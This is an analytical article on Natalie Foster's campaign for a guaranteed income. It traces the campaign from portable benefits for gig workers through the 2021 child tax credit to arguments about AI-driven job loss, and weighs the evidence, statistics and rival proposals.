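# Natalie Foster's case for a guaranteed income in an age of automation and AI

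## Who is Natalie Foster, and what does she mean by a guaranteed income?

Natalie Foster is an American political organiser and writer who campaigns for a guaranteed income, a regular cash payment from government with no conditions on work or spending. In 2016 she founded the Economic Security Project (ESP) to promote such payments, with Chris Hughes, a co-founder of Facebook, and Dorian Warren, a scholar and organiser. Her book *The Guarantee: Inside the Fight for America's Next Economy* came out in 2024. She argues more broadly that pay in the United States has become too low and unsteady for many people to build a life on, that automation and artificial intelligence (AI) may make this worse, and that government should guarantee everyone a minimum standard of living.

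### An organiser's career

Foster grew up in Kansas, the daughter of a preacher, and studied at Pepperdine, a conservative Christian university in California. She told Nonprofit Quarterly in 2024 that she discovered organising in college, where she heard a visiting speaker, the philosopher Cornel West, say that justice is what love looks like in public, a line she still repeats.

Her early jobs were in online campaigning. According to the Aspen Institute, a policy organisation that made her a senior fellow on the future of work, she was deputy organising director at the progressive campaign group MoveOn and built the first digital department at the Sierra Club, an environmental organisation. She was also digital director of Organizing for America, which kept Barack Obama's campaign network going after his election. She then co-founded the campaign group Rebuild the Dream with the activist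 Van Jones, and ran it. In 2013 she helped launch Peers to support people who worked through online platforms, according to the Institute for New Economic Thinking's profile *Natalie Foster*.

Foster was president of the Economic Security Project when the book appeared, and the group still gave her that title in October 2025. By mid-2026, its *Board of Directors* page listed her as "Board Member and Co-founder", with Hughes as chair and Taylor Jo Isenberg as executive director. It listed no president.

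Foster is not an academic economist and does not present herself as one. She told Nonprofit Quarterly that her trade is moving ideas from the margins to the mainstream, and that the method of the Economic Security Project (ESP) is to provoke people with a big idea, make the idea respectable, and then win. Making it respectable takes white papers and journals, but also leaders from different communities who can speak for the idea. As it approached its sixth year, ESP said it had invested more than $25 million in research, trials, coalitions and work on how the public talks about the economy. So when Foster cites a finding, the research is usually someone else's, and in some cases her own group helped pay for it.

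### Guaranteed, but not always universal

The Stanford Basic Income Lab's *What is Basic Income* gives five conditions for a universal basic income (UBI): the payment goes to everyone in a community, has no conditions attached, goes to individuals, comes regularly and comes in cash. It describes a guaranteed income as also being regular, unconditional cash, but paid only to particular residents. Widerquist (2024), who writes on basic income at Georgetown University's campus in Qatar, adds that the payment should be permanent and says the movement still disagrees over the definition.

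ESP's staff have used the term a little loosely. In a 2021 presentation to the New Mexico Legislature, they defined guaranteed income as regular cash "accessible to members of a community", with no strings attached and no work requirement, which leaves room for a payment to everybody. On their next slide, which compared it with UBI, they treated it as money for people in precarious situations or with higher need. They also wanted the cash to supplement existing benefits, unlike those who would fund a basic income by scrapping the rest of the welfare state.

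The looser sense fits Foster better. In that sense, a guaranteed income is any regular, unconditional payment from government, whether it goes to everyone or only to people below some income, and UBI is the version that goes to everyone. She cares less about who gets the money than about whether they can rely on it. In the Aspen Institute's May 2024 book talk, *The Guarantee*, she said it was acceptable to start with parents, or with people under an income limit, "as long as it is guaranteed with no strings attached each month". She called this one of the shifts in her thinking. That year she also told Pitchfork Economics, a podcast that the investor Nick Hanauer co-hosts, that after a decade of work on tax credits and cash she had come to see "guaranteed" as the radical word in the whole vocabulary.

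Her standard example is the child tax credit, a tax break for parents that Congress enlarged in 2021 and, for six months, paid out as a monthly cheque. In Denizen's *Guaranteed Income with Natalie Foster and Dorian Warren*, a podcast conversation from that year, she put the income cut-off at $400,000, said 92 per cent of American parents were receiving the money, and described it as guaranteed but not universal. Alaska's yearly dividend is roughly the reverse. The state pays it to every resident, child or adult, from a fund built on oil royalties, but the amount varies with the fund's performance and isn't known in advance. Foster nonetheless praised it to Capital & Main, a California news site, as a model for a national income floor, because Alaskans regard the fund as wealth they own in common.

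Supporters of UBI think she gives up too much. Denizen's host, Jenny Stefanotti, raised the usual worry that when a payment marks people out as poor, stigma keeps some who qualify from claiming it. Foster replied by pointing to the scale of need and did not address stigma directly. The Roosevelt Institute's *An Equal Playing Field* makes the case in more political terms. Polls show that Americans of both parties favour more money for Social Security, the public pension, but are much cooler towards TANF, the cash welfare programme that mostly supports poor mothers and their children. The paper acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect, because Social Security recipients need a work history and so appear to have earned the money. The child tax credit is also awkward evidence for this side, because it reached nearly every parent and Congress still let the monthly cheques lapse. Foster would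 say, though, that six months was too short for families to come to depend on them.

That lapse also shows a problem with the word "guaranteed". Economic Security Project's *Right on Time* (2026) counts more than 250 guaranteed income pilots across 40 states and the District of Columbia over the past decade. A pilot pays a limited group for a limited time, and the people in it know that the money will stop. These trials therefore cannot fully measure what it is like to receive a permanent income.

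### How high is the floor?

Foster wants what she calls an economic floor, a level of income and basic services below which nobody can fall. When Hanauer pressed her on this on the podcast Pitchfork Economics, she described the income part as a cheque that arrives every month whatever happens. "If they lose their job, the check still comes", she said, and it also comes if they are promoted. Hanauer objected that this was an idea and not a floor, and asked whether $10 a month would count.

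She replied that the amount is a policy decision, noting that the trial in Stockton, California, paid $500 a month and others have paid different sums. In her view, the payment is a floor because it comes no matter what and people can plan around it. This answer is coherent, but it changes the meaning of "floor", which ordinarily implies a minimum level. Five hundred dollars a month is $6,000 a year, and ESP conceded in a presentation in New Mexico that pilot payments had been too small to cover all basic needs. Someone who loses a job and has only that cheque can still face a large drop in income. Her reply establishes that the money is dependable but leaves open whether it is enough, and the cost of the scheme depends on the amount.

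Foster's promise that a promotion won't end the payment conflicts with an income limit, since a big enough pay rise would put someone over it. She can keep the promise if the limit is very high, as it was for the child tax credit, or if the programme selects people by something other than their own earnings. Stockton did the latter. By her account on Denizen, the organisers picked recipients at random from neighbourhoods at or below the city's median income. That works for 125 families in one city, but a national scheme would have to choose between paying nearly everyone and cutting people off as they earn more. Foster leaves that choice to politicians.

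### Seven guarantees

Foster told Pitchfork Economics that cash is "just the beginning, not the end". KQED, the public broadcaster in San Francisco, gives the book's full list: housing, health care, college, dignified work, family care, an inheritance and an income floor. The table pairs each with an example from her 2024 interviews and talks.

| Guarantee | What Foster has in mind | An example she gives |
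|---|---|---|
| Housing | More homes off the speculative market, and protection for tenants | Montgomery County, Maryland, whose housing authority has built over 1,000 such homes |
| Health care | Cover that survives the loss of a job | Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, which took in millions during the pandemic |
| College | Higher education as a public good, free of debt | Federal cancellation of student loans |
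| Good work | One job that pays for food and rent | Efforts to turn domestic work into well-paid jobs with benefits |
| Family care | Affordable care for children, older people and disabled people | Washington State's public insurance for long-term care |
| Inheritance | A trust fund for every child at birth, open to them as adults (a "baby bond") | Connecticut's scheme of 2021 |
| Income | A monthly cheque with no conditions | The expanded child tax credit |

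Some of these are guarantees only in a loose sense. A thousand homes in Maryland, for example, give security to their residents but not to people on the waiting list. Foster is fairly open about this. She calls the seven a compass, and she treats public options such as the Maryland housing as one route towards a guarantee. She also does not claim that the list is complete. She chose these seven as an organiser might, because she saw political progress on each of them, whereas an economist starting from basic needs would probably have included food.

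One good reason for Foster not to stop at cash is that it doesn't itself add housing. Cash helps a family pay rent, but where homes are scarce, some of the extra money is likely to end up with landlords. Foster told the Pitchfork hosts that the floor also needs work on the supply side, including building housing and making health care function. When the moderator of her Aspen talk asked which guarantee mattered most, she started with housing.

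Foster describes household finances as a stool with three legs: wages, other income such as tax credits and guaranteed payments, and wealth, meaning what people own minus what they owe. She thinks wealth is probably the most important, though she has spent ten years working on the second leg. She puts the wealth of white families in America at about ten times that of Black families. A monthly payment that goes on groceries and overdue bills will barely narrow that gap, but a lump sum at eighteen might. *The One Way America Can Meaningfully Address Poverty* (2024), a TIME essay she wrote with the economist Darrick Hamilton, also pairs steady income with help to build wealth. It opens on Atlanta, where the racial wealth gap is 46 to one.

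### The comparison with business

When interviewers suggest that this amounts to handouts, Foster points to what companies already get. Patents protect their inventions, courts enforce their contracts, and shareholders are not personally liable for what a corporation does. Michigan Advance's *Michigan League for Public Policy Forum examines how inequality breeds gaps* (2026) reports that she added a stable currency and property rights in a spring 2026 speech, and asked why the country had built nothing comparable for people. Open Road Media's description of her book, *The Guarantee*, also mentions bailouts and bankruptcy protection.

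The comparison shows that American capitalism already includes public guarantees. It also supports her view that people take more risks when they cannot lose everything, which is the reasoning behind limited liability. She often calls guarantees a trampoline, an image she credits to the venture capitalist Roy Bahat. But most of the guarantees on her list are rules rather than payments. Limited liability, for example, caps an investor's losses without providing a monthly cheque. Bailouts are closer to what she is asking for, but they are unpopular. Someone could accept all her points about patents and courts and still think that a national guaranteed income costs too much.

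Hanauer agreed with Foster on housing and college, but after she left the programme he raised a different worry. If 85 per cent of people used a guarantee well and 15 per cent did not, he thought, anger at the 15 per cent could wreck support for the guarantee. His co-host replied that Hanauer had no evidence for this, and that employment had recovered fast after the pandemic while families were still receiving the child tax credit. Neither had a figure for how many people would stop contributing.

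### King, Roosevelt and Hamilton

Foster takes the idea of an income guarantee from Martin Luther King Jr. In his last book, *Where Do We Go from Here: Chaos or Community?* (1967), King proposed to end poverty directly through "a now widely discussed measure, the guaranteed income". Foster describes how Michael Tubbs read the book as a student at Stanford, made notes in the margins, and took the idea with him when he became mayor of Stockton. On Denizen, Warren also credited the Black Panther Party and above all the National Welfare Rights Organization, a movement of poor Black women who, he thinks, pushed King towards the idea.

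The broader list owes more to Franklin Roosevelt, who in 1944 called for an economic bill of rights that included useful and well-paid jobs, decent homes, medical care and education. Four of Foster's seven guarantees have clear counterparts in Roosevelt's list. The baby bond is much newer, and Foster traces it to a paper by Hamilton and his fellow economist Sandy Darity, whose idea Senator Cory Booker took up in his 2020 presidential campaign.

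Hamilton also led her to expand her campaigning from cash to all seven. He had been updating Roosevelt's rights for a multiracial country, and Foster says a conversation with him made her scattered causes fit together. She likes to describe him asking a room full of economists absorbed in their data what the economy is for. When nobody answered, he said it was for human flourishing.

Foster's sense of timing comes partly from the free-market economist Milton Friedman, who wrote that what happens in a crisis depends on the ideas that are lying around. She uses the line in her book and applies it to the pandemic. In her reading, ESP and its allies had spent years on pilots and papers, so lawmakers already knew the idea of regular cash when Congress needed to get money to families quickly.

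## How did she argue for cash before generative AI?

Foster's support for cash payments grew out of her involvement with gig work, paid tasks that people find through online platforms such as Uber, usually without employee status. When she helped launch Peers in 2013, this business was usually called the sharing economy, and she was enthusiastic about it. Sustainable Brands interviewed her about the launch and described Peers as a collaboration with companies such as Airbnb and TaskRabbit, an app for hiring people to do odd jobs. She told the site that sharing was "a huge movement" and cited a Forbes estimate that people would earn $3.5 billion from their cars, homes, skills and time by the end of that year.

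The Next City article *In newly launched Peers.org the sharing economy gets a posse* reported that the organisers had spent months on study and house parties. They found people who were happy with Etsy, Uber or a local tool-sharing scheme but saw what they did as one-off transactions. Peers set out to give them a common story and a voice when the companies dealt with regulators. Someone who wants to rent out a spare room and a company like Airbnb want much the same thing from a regulator, but workers and companies have less in common on who pays if a worker gets hurt.

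In a September 2015 Roosevelt Institute video, Foster called for a safety net for people who live "much more fluid and free lives" but face more economic instability. She said people should stop thinking about jobs and start talking about livelihoods.

### One job, one employer

In the United States, health insurance, sick pay and a pension usually come with a job. The Century Foundation, a progressive think tank, traces much of this to 1950, when the United Auto Workers got General Motors, and then Ford and Chrysler, to provide a pension, health insurance and pay rises tied to productivity. The union had decided it would do better bargaining with employers than waiting for government. Other companies, including some without unions, later adopted similar terms.

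Employment law is built on the same model. An employee has a right to the minimum wage and can usually join a union and claim unemployment insurance. An independent contractor has more control over the work but gives up most of that protection. Companies therefore have a reason to prefer contractors. The foundation cites one estimate that misclassifying an employee as a contractor saves 20 to 40 per cent of labour costs. Someone who drives for three apps can work a full week and have no employer who owes them anything beyond the fares.

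Foster's answer was portable benefits: sick pay, insurance and pensions that belong to the worker and move from job to job. In November 2015 she was a fellow at the Institute for the Future, a research organisation in Palo Alto. The institute announced in *Portable Benefits* that she and its director, Marina Gorbis, had joined a varied group in a letter to policymakers. The heads of Lyft, Instacart, Handy and Etsy signed it, according to Weinberg, then a Harvard law student. So did Andy Stern, a former president of the Service Employees International Union, and David Rolf, who led one of its locals in Seattle. Uber did not sign. The signatories wanted benefits that were universal, independent of any one job and pro-rated, so a company that bought ten hours of someone's work would pay in for ten hours.

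The signatories proposed no specific policy, and some had awkward reasons for their interest. BuzzFeed News reported in *Tech Companies Facing Lawsuits Search For Solutions For Gig Workers* that workers were suing Lyft, Handy and Instacart for treating them as contractors. Shannon Liss-Riordan, a lawyer in several such cases, called portable benefits an admirable goal but no excuse for evading existing law. She also asked whether taxpayers or the companies would pay, which the signatories had not settled. Peers itself had venture capital by then and was preparing a portable benefits product, but Foster no longer ran the organization. Shareable reported that she had handed it over to Shelby Clark, the founder of a car-sharing company.

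Foster had a working example in New York's Black Car Fund, which adds about 2.5 per cent to drivers' fares and spends the money on insurance against injuries at work. She described it in a podcast interview with the writer Jacob Morgan, who summarises the conversation in *The Changing Nature of Work*. Later, in *A fund for NYC drivers models how benefits could work*, she and Rolf praised the fund for adding free telemedicine and eye tests. Passengers pay the surcharge, so drivers get benefits without first having to establish that they are employees.

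Splinter's *How to make sure the future doesn't ruin your job* quotes Foster describing the problem at the Real Future Fair in Oakland in late 2016: "Gone are the days where we had one job and we had one employer." She thought a federal system of portable benefits was a long way off and wanted to build one in cities and states first.

Jakada Imani of the Workers Lab, who shared the stage with her, distrusted nostalgia for factory jobs. He said they were bad jobs until people organised and made them good ones, and that unions were declining because they were under attack. If Imani is right, lost bargaining power is mainly to blame, not new technology, and the obvious remedy is stronger unions. Foster agreed that wages had stagnated as unions declined. But she also praised the Independent Drivers Guild, a group for Uber and Lyft drivers in New York that gets some of its funding from Uber and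 has no collective bargaining rights.

### How cash came in

Pro-rated benefits build up as people work, so they give little to people with few hours and nothing to people without work. Unconditional cash doesn't depend on work, so it is the more natural remedy if machines are about to take people's jobs. By 2016, many people in Silicon Valley were discussing it for that reason.

Kim (2016) interviewed Foster and Chris Hughes for *As Our Jobs Are Automated*, a September report for the public broadcaster NPR. Foster spoke almost as an observer. She said Silicon Valley's interest in a basic income was "one part guilt and one part optimism", and that the idea of giving people money they hadn't worked for "challenges a lot of people". Hughes made the stronger claim that, in Kim's paraphrase, there would be no alternative to a basic income because decently paid jobs were disappearing for millions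 of people.

That December, the Economic Security Project published its founding document, *Statement of Belief, Signed by 100+ Leaders* (2016). The signatories named automation, globalisation and financialisation (the growing weight of finance in the economy) as the forces changing work. They promised research and experiments but did not commit to a particular scheme, which allowed for a very mixed list of names. Sam Altman, who now runs OpenAI, signed as president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, alongside Alicia Garza of Black Lives Matter, the former labour secretary Robert Reich and policy staff from the Niskanen Center, a think tank. Stern, Rolf and Gorbis, who had all backed the letter on portable benefits, signed too, so Foster brought part of her earlier coalition with her.

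Three days later, the Economic Security Project published a launch essay, *The time has come to design, develop, and organize* (2016). The group's website gives no author, but PBS SoCal's *Facebook Co-Founder, Chris Hughes, and Labor Expert Natalie Foster* quotes from it as Hughes's writing. Although Foster co-chaired the group, the essay is therefore better evidence of his views than of hers. Hughes complained of flat household incomes and soaring prices for health care, education and housing. He wrote that automation and globalisation had made nearly half of all jobs "piecemeal, part-time, and contingent", and added, "We don't need to wait for the onslaught of artificial intelligence".

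Hughes clearly expected AI to do damage, but he based his case on damage he thought had already happened. The argument could therefore still hold if the forecast about AI turns out wrong, but it depends on how unstable work had become by 2016, and his numbers on that were weak.

### How many people had unstable work?

Hughes told NPR that 40 per cent of jobs were contingent, "meaning they're part-time, independent contractors, Uber drivers". He probably had in mind a figure from the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor. Morgan, summarising the podcast with Foster, gives the same figure and notes that it includes part-time work. Many part-timers have one employer and a lasting contract, and some of them want short hours. Including them makes the total much larger but does little to show whether the ordinary employer is disappearing.

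The economists Lawrence Katz and Alan Krueger used a narrower measure. They counted only people whose main job was as an independent contractor, an on-call worker, a temporary agency worker or an employee contracted out to other companies. The government had not run a survey since 2005, so they ran one in 2015. Katz and Krueger (2016), in *The Rise and Nature of Alternative Work Arrangements in the United States*, reported a rise from 10.1 per cent of workers in 2005 to 15.8 per cent in 2015. Online platforms such as Uber accounted for only about half a percentage point of that.

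Most of the rise disappeared in later estimates. The Bureau of Labor Statistics repeated the official survey in 2017 and found 10.1 per cent of workers in these arrangements, slightly below its 2005 figure of 10.7 per cent. Katz and Krueger (2019), in *Understanding Trends in Alternative Work Arrangements in the United States*, re-examined their data to find out why. Their online panel had too many people with more than one job, 13.1 per cent compared with 5.2 per cent in the government's monthly household survey. Correcting for this alone cut their estimate from 15.8 to 13.7 per cent.

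Unemployment was also higher in 2015 than in 2017, and a weak job market may push people out of ordinary employment. About half the answers in the official survey come from another household member, who may not know the details of a relative's job. After allowing for all this, Katz and Krueger put the increase over the decade at one to two percentage points instead of five.

Citing the 2017 official count, Foster and Rolf wrote that 15.5 million people depended on such arrangements for their main job. That was more than one worker in ten, and more people than worked in manufacturing. This figure is much better than 40 per cent, but it doesn't show that such work was growing, and the trend since 2005 was flat or slightly down. They also reported that these workers were 50 per cent more likely than others to lack health insurance. The uninsured share had nonetheless fallen from more than a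 third to under a quarter since 2005, which they thought was probably due in large part to the Affordable Care Act, Barack Obama's health reform.

The vocabulary adds to the confusion. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, in its *Contingent and Alternative Employment Arrangements Technical Note*, calls a job contingent if it is temporary or the worker expects it to last only a limited time. It asks separately about contracting, agency work and on-call work, which it calls alternative arrangements. A freelance accountant with steady clients has an alternative arrangement but not a contingent job, while a shop assistant on the payroll for the Christmas season has only a contingent job.

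The overlap between the two groups is small. *Employed people with alternative and traditional work arrangements by contingent status*, the bureau's table for July 2023, shows 16.3 million people in alternative arrangements, fewer than one in ten of whom also had a contingent job. Without double counting, the two groups make up about 13 per cent of workers, a third of Hughes's figure.

Counts that include side work are higher. The New Democrat Coalition's *Creating a 21st Century Social Contract* (2018), from a group of House Democrats, cites a New York Federal Reserve estimate that roughly 34 per cent of adults did some alternative work. Katz and Krueger found that tax filings for self-employment income rose from 12.9 per cent of total employment in 2000 to 16.6 per cent in 2016, mostly because more people were earning small sums on top of other income. They suspect that household surveys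 miss much casual work.

| Share | What it counts | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 40% of jobs | Contractors, platform workers and part-timers | Hughes, speaking to Kim in 2016 |
| 34% of adults | Any alternative work, including on the side | New York Federal Reserve, cited by the New Democrat Coalition |
| 15.8% of workers | Alternative arrangements in the main job, 2015 | First estimate by Katz and Krueger |
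| 13.7% of workers | The same, with fewer multiple job holders in the sample | Reweighted estimate by Katz and Krueger |
| 10.1% of workers | Alternative arrangements in the main job, 2017 | Official survey, cited by Katz and Krueger |
| 4.3% of workers | Temporary jobs only, 2023 | Bureau of Labor Statistics |

These counts suggest that more Americans were earning a little extra outside their main job, but that main jobs had changed much less than Foster implied in Oakland. About nine in ten workers still had a conventional work arrangement.

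She had already made a better argument to Morgan. She told him that most people would choose a steady middle-class job if they could get one, but that such jobs had given way to low-paid work with few benefits at employers such as Walmart and McDonald's. Most people who work there are ordinary employees, so this argument doesn't depend on the gig statistics.

### The pandemic and the child tax credit

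In 2021 Foster got a national example of cash payments. Congress raised the child tax credit from $2,000 a child to $3,000, or $3,600 for children under six (Bloomberg Tax, *IRS Miscalculated Thousands of Child Tax Credits, TIGTA Says*, 2023). From July to December, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) paid up to half of the credit in advance, in monthly payments of $250 or $300 a child. The Treasury inspector general who audits the IRS reported 216.9 million payments worth $93.5 billion (TIGTA, 2023).

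Congress also stopped tying the credit to earnings. Foster said at an event in March 2023 that, before this change, half of African-American children lived in households that earned too little to receive the full credit. The change did more than the larger sum to make the credit resemble a guaranteed income.

She has given different accounts of how many people it reached. In 2021 she said 92 per cent of parents, and at the 2023 event she said 99 per cent of American children. In Equitable Growth's 2024 *In Conversation with Natalie Foster*, she said that "we sent every parent a check for 6 months".

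That last claim is wrong. The highest earners did not qualify, and the IRS missed many people who did. TIGTA (2022) found that the IRS had failed to send 8.3 million payments, worth about $3.7 billion, to 4.1 million eligible taxpayers, while 1.5 million ineligible taxpayers received money. The IRS worked from earlier tax returns and from online tools for people who don't file, so it could easily overlook parents who had neither filed a return nor used the tools, and who are likely to be among the poorest. They could still claim the credit on a later tax return, but they would receive it as a refund the following spring instead of as monthly income.

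Automation, meanwhile, had become a minor part of the discussion. Foster moderated the Aspen Institute's *The Promise of Guaranteed Income* (2023), and its host, Maureen Conway, opened by saying that the real threat to workers "is not robots" but insecure, badly paid jobs. Roy Bahat, a panellist, recalled that business people used to want a basic income as a defence against automation. He had worked on a study of the future of work about five years earlier and concluded that the problems were "already here right now".

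Foster expected care work to be the largest occupation by 2040, and she herself brought up automation to say that it did not threaten these jobs, because people want human beings to look after them. She gave no evidence for this, and it counts against the idea that machines make cash necessary.

Her main argument that day was that cash gives workers bargaining power. After the stimulus cheques and the monthly credit, she said, a record number of workers quit, and most of them found new jobs that seemed to pay better. Dorian Warren called a guaranteed income a "universal strike fund". This partly answers Imani, since people who can afford to walk out can also ask for more. But employers were short of staff in those years, which would have raised both quits and wages without any cheques, and it is hard to separate the effect of six monthly payments from the effect of that shortage.

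When Foster presented her book at the Aspen Institute in May 2024, ChatGPT had been public for eighteen months. She said that a quarter of Americans had nothing saved for retirement and that four in ten could not find $400 in an emergency, and she blamed fifty years of economic policy. She mentioned AI in passing, saying the country stood "on this precipice of the age of AI".

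## What does she argue now that AI is the issue?

Foster has said fairly little about AI in public, and mostly in single sentences. At the Aspen talk, she mentioned the age of AI and then called for an economy that supports human flourishing and "stability for the American worker", according to the Aspen Institute's transcript. She did not say what she expected AI to do to jobs.

Her most specific prediction is that AI will spare care work. On Pitchfork Economics in 2024, she called it "future-proof against AI" because people will always want caregivers for their loved ones. She had said much the same about automation a year earlier. She may well be right about what families want, but fewer could pay for care if AI cut incomes elsewhere. She would presumably want public money to cover it, since family care is one of her seven guarantees.

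AI can also make a care job worse without replacing the carer. In *Ideas for Shared Economic Prosperity in the AI Transition*, a policy brief for ESP, Chao (2026) describes apps that match nurses with hospital shifts. The apps often offer different nurses different pay, and sometimes encourage them to compete by naming the lowest hourly rate they would accept.

Foster's fullest comments on AI came in The New Republic's *The Left-Wing Policy That AI Evangelists Suddenly Love* (2025). The article opens with Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all work within thirty years. Its co-founder Tamay Besiroglu had suggested that UBI could keep laid-off workers in comfort. Foster called the policy a trampoline instead of a net, a floor from which people can jump up and live on their own terms. They can't do that, she said, if they are working hand to mouth or in deep economic uncertainty, "which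 is what the future holds without bold policy interventions".

That is the closest she comes to calling a guaranteed income necessary. But she was predicting uncertainty, a weaker claim than saying jobs will vanish, and "bold policy" could mean any of her seven guarantees.

In 2024 she had used the trampoline metaphor to explain why Americans started more businesses during the pandemic. She told the Aspen audience that small business creation rose by 24 per cent in 2021 and 2022 after decades of decline, and she attributed this to people having a little money behind them. The pandemic also shut existing firms and moved customers online, so cash is only one possible cause. The metaphor suits someone who loses a job and can find or create another, but it is less reassuring if AI leaves fewer jobs to find.

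Foster also told The New Republic that a few powerful tech companies were shaping AI without regulation, and that the country needed policy for these concentrated markets as well as social policy. In 2013, by contrast, she launched Peers in collaboration with platform companies. She also told the magazine that the blueprints already exist and "we just need the political will". The child tax credit is a partial blueprint, but most parents received it on top of wages, and Congress did not design it to support a household whose wages had stopped.

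Two months later, Foster (2025) made her case in *How an Inclusive Economy Supports Healthy Families* without mentioning AI. She argued that families know best how to manage their own money, that a safety net protects their health, and that deliberate policy choices produced the racial wealth gap. She was writing for a health foundation, which may explain the emphasis, but the essay still suggests that AI is an extra reason for a position she already held. By mid-2026 she had also discussed AI, inequality, the cost of living and California politics with the climate campaigner May Boeve on Boeve's podcast, *How We Build This*. The conversation ended on "hope punk", the belief that no saviour is coming but communities can still build something better.

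### What her organisation proposes

Chao's brief, published in April 2026, is much more detailed, but it gives the organisation's view, which may not be Foster's. Because some people expect AI to make work obsolete and others expect it to create new jobs, Chao wants government to prepare for both.

She proposes an income floor, which would give people who lose their jobs direct cash to help them through the shock. She also wants to improve unemployment insurance, because only 26 per cent of unemployed people in 2022 had applied for it since leaving their last job. A stronger public health system would let people who lose a job keep their health cover. A four-day week might share out the remaining work, although she notes that employers could cut pay to match.

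Chao cites the economists Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo, who found that the American tax code favours investment in robots and software over investment in people. She mentions corporate and wealth taxes as possible remedies, and an "AI dividend", modelled on Alaska's oil fund, that would pay people for the use of their data. Michael Tubbs, Foster's ally from Stockton, made a similar case to The New Republic, saying that everyone should own a stake in AI because everyone's data and experience went into it.

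The rest of the brief is about markets and prices. A few companies control the chips, computing power and cloud services that other AI developers need, and Chao suggests rules to make them serve competitors on equal terms. She also wants to stop companies using AI to raise prices. Corporate landlords used an algorithm from RealPage to coordinate rents, which cost tenants an average of $70 a month. She cites another estimate that growth in data centres will add about $70 a month to the average family's electricity bill in the large region served by PJM, a grid operator. These rules also protect the value of the cash, because a household that paid both increases would lose $140 a month, more than a quarter of a $500 monthly payment.

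Politico's *Who Will Benefit From the AI Boom?* (2026) noted that much of this was already familiar in Sacramento. ESP's advocacy arm there had co-sponsored SB 53, a 2025 state law that regulates developers of the most advanced AI.

Chao warns that nobody should use her cash proposal to justify replacing workers with machines, or as a substitute for giving those workers a say in how employers adopt AI. A company that can point to a government cheque will find layoffs easier to defend, and taxpayers will bear part of the cost.

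Chao's income floor is also narrower than Foster's. Foster wants a cheque that continues whether people are promoted or laid off, while Chao proposes cash for displaced workers and doesn't specify how much they would get, for how long, or who would count as displaced. Deciding who counts would be hard. Some companies cut staff because of what they hope AI will do, others may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, and a graduate whom nobody hires hasn't lost a job. Foster's version avoids these problems because eligibility wouldn't depend on why someone's income is low.

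The Economic Security Project's staff have since moved further towards targeting. In their August 2026 report, *Right on Time*, they recommend cash programmes for moments of transition, such as a layoff or the birth of a child, added one at a time. Employers lay off or fire 21 million American workers a year, and the staff think AI is making more families vulnerable to such shocks. They expect voters to accept help at these moments more readily than cash in general. This looks easier to pass than a permanent national guaranteed income, but a payment that starts after a layoff is closer to unemployment insurance than to Foster's income floor.

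Chris Hughes, the group's chair, does not expect work to end. In Open to Debate's *Will AI Make Work Obsolete?* (2026), a debate held in February, he argued "No" against the economist Simon Johnson and Andrew Yang, who ran for president in 2020 on a promise of UBI. This view is compatible with his 2016 case for a basic income, because jobs can get worse even if they don't run out.

### From AI to a monthly cheque

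Foster has not set out a full argument from AI to a guaranteed income, but she and others supply the pieces:

1. Most people depend on a job for their income. Mureithi (2026), in *AI Is Reshaping Work. Economic Security Must Evolve Too*, an article for the Basic Income Earth Network, adds that businesses depend on those wages too, because workers are also their customers.
2. AI may remove jobs or lower pay. Chao treats this as a serious possibility of unknown size. Foster predicts only uncertainty.
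3. The gains will go to a small group. Foster points to the power of a few companies, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell told The New Republic that most of the gains would probably go to the technology's owners.
4. Existing aid misses many people who need it. Chao supplies the figure of 26 per cent.
5. A payment that never stops would bridge the gap. This is Foster's step, but when she told Pitchfork Economics that the cheque would still come after a job loss, she was not talking about AI.

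The 26 per cent figure makes the fourth step look stronger than it is. It is a share of unemployed people who had left a job for any reason, including people who quit, who usually can't claim. Workers who lose their jobs to AI would probably apply more often. Low take-up is also a reason to repair unemployment insurance, as Chao herself recommends.

Contractors are a better example for Foster's argument. One of the Economic Security Project's fellows is working with rideshare drivers on protections against AI and automation as self-driving cars arrive. Drivers who work as contractors usually can't claim unemployment insurance, but they could receive a guaranteed income without having to prove anything about an employer.

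The fifth step depends on the amount. Suppose a worker loses a job that paid $3,500 a month. A guaranteed $500 a month, as in Stockton, replaces 14 per cent of that wage and leaves a gap of $3,000. A payment of $1,000, which The New Republic gives as the usual maximum in trials, replaces 29 per cent and leaves a gap of $2,500. The worker may also have lost health insurance. The payments started before the layoff and don't increase after it, so the total income of a worker receiving $500 falls from $4,000 to $500.

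Unemployment insurance would help more at first. If it paid 40 per cent of the old wage for six months, the worker would get $1,400 a month, or $8,400 in all. The $500 payment would take seventeen months to add up to more than that, and the $1,000 payment would take nine. A permanent payment is most valuable to someone who is out of work for a long time. Foster's case is therefore much stronger if AI shuts some people out of work for years than if it mostly causes short spells between jobs, for which better insurance would do more.

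Even then, the five steps show only that people would need some income that doesn't come from a job, and a guaranteed income is just one way to provide it. Hertel-Fernandez (2026), in *Solidarity Insurance for AI*, proposes that unions run a new system of jobless benefits and retraining, which would also bring workers into contact with unions. The proposal addresses Imani's point in Oakland that workers' real problem was lost bargaining power.

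*Economic Policy for AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper, compares 24 policies and favours a negative income tax, under which government tops up low incomes and withdraws the money as earnings rise. The ranking comes from an automated evaluation, not trials with people. A negative income tax is a guaranteed income in the broad sense, but it would break Foster's promise that people keep the cheque when they are promoted. The steps above give reasons to think her version would be useful. To show that it is necessary, she would have to explain why these alternatives would fail, and she hasn't.

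### Musk's and Altman's versions

Silicon Valley's best-known advocates of universal payments base their case on much bolder forecasts. Elon Musk predicted in 2024 that AI would eventually do everything, so that "no job is needed", and that people would receive a "universal high income". According to Axios' *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks*, he has since called for the federal government to send the cheques, and argued that robots would produce so much growth that the payments would not cause inflation.

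In 2016, Altman signed ESP's founding statement and wrote that he was fairly confident some version of a basic income would arrive nationally as technology eliminated traditional jobs. He now prefers "universal basic compute", which would give people access to AI's productive power instead of a fixed sum of money. In April 2026, his company, OpenAI, proposed a public wealth fund, a four-day week, and taxes on automated labour and on the returns from AI.

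Musk's promise at least fits the size of the problem he describes, since $500 a month would be a poor substitute for wages in a world without jobs. But even if goods were abundant, they would still have to be distributed. The New Republic made this objection to the idea that AI will bring about UBI, pointing out that governments would have to enact it and that Washington was then cutting the safety net. Unlike Musk's forecast, Foster's remark about political will addresses that problem.

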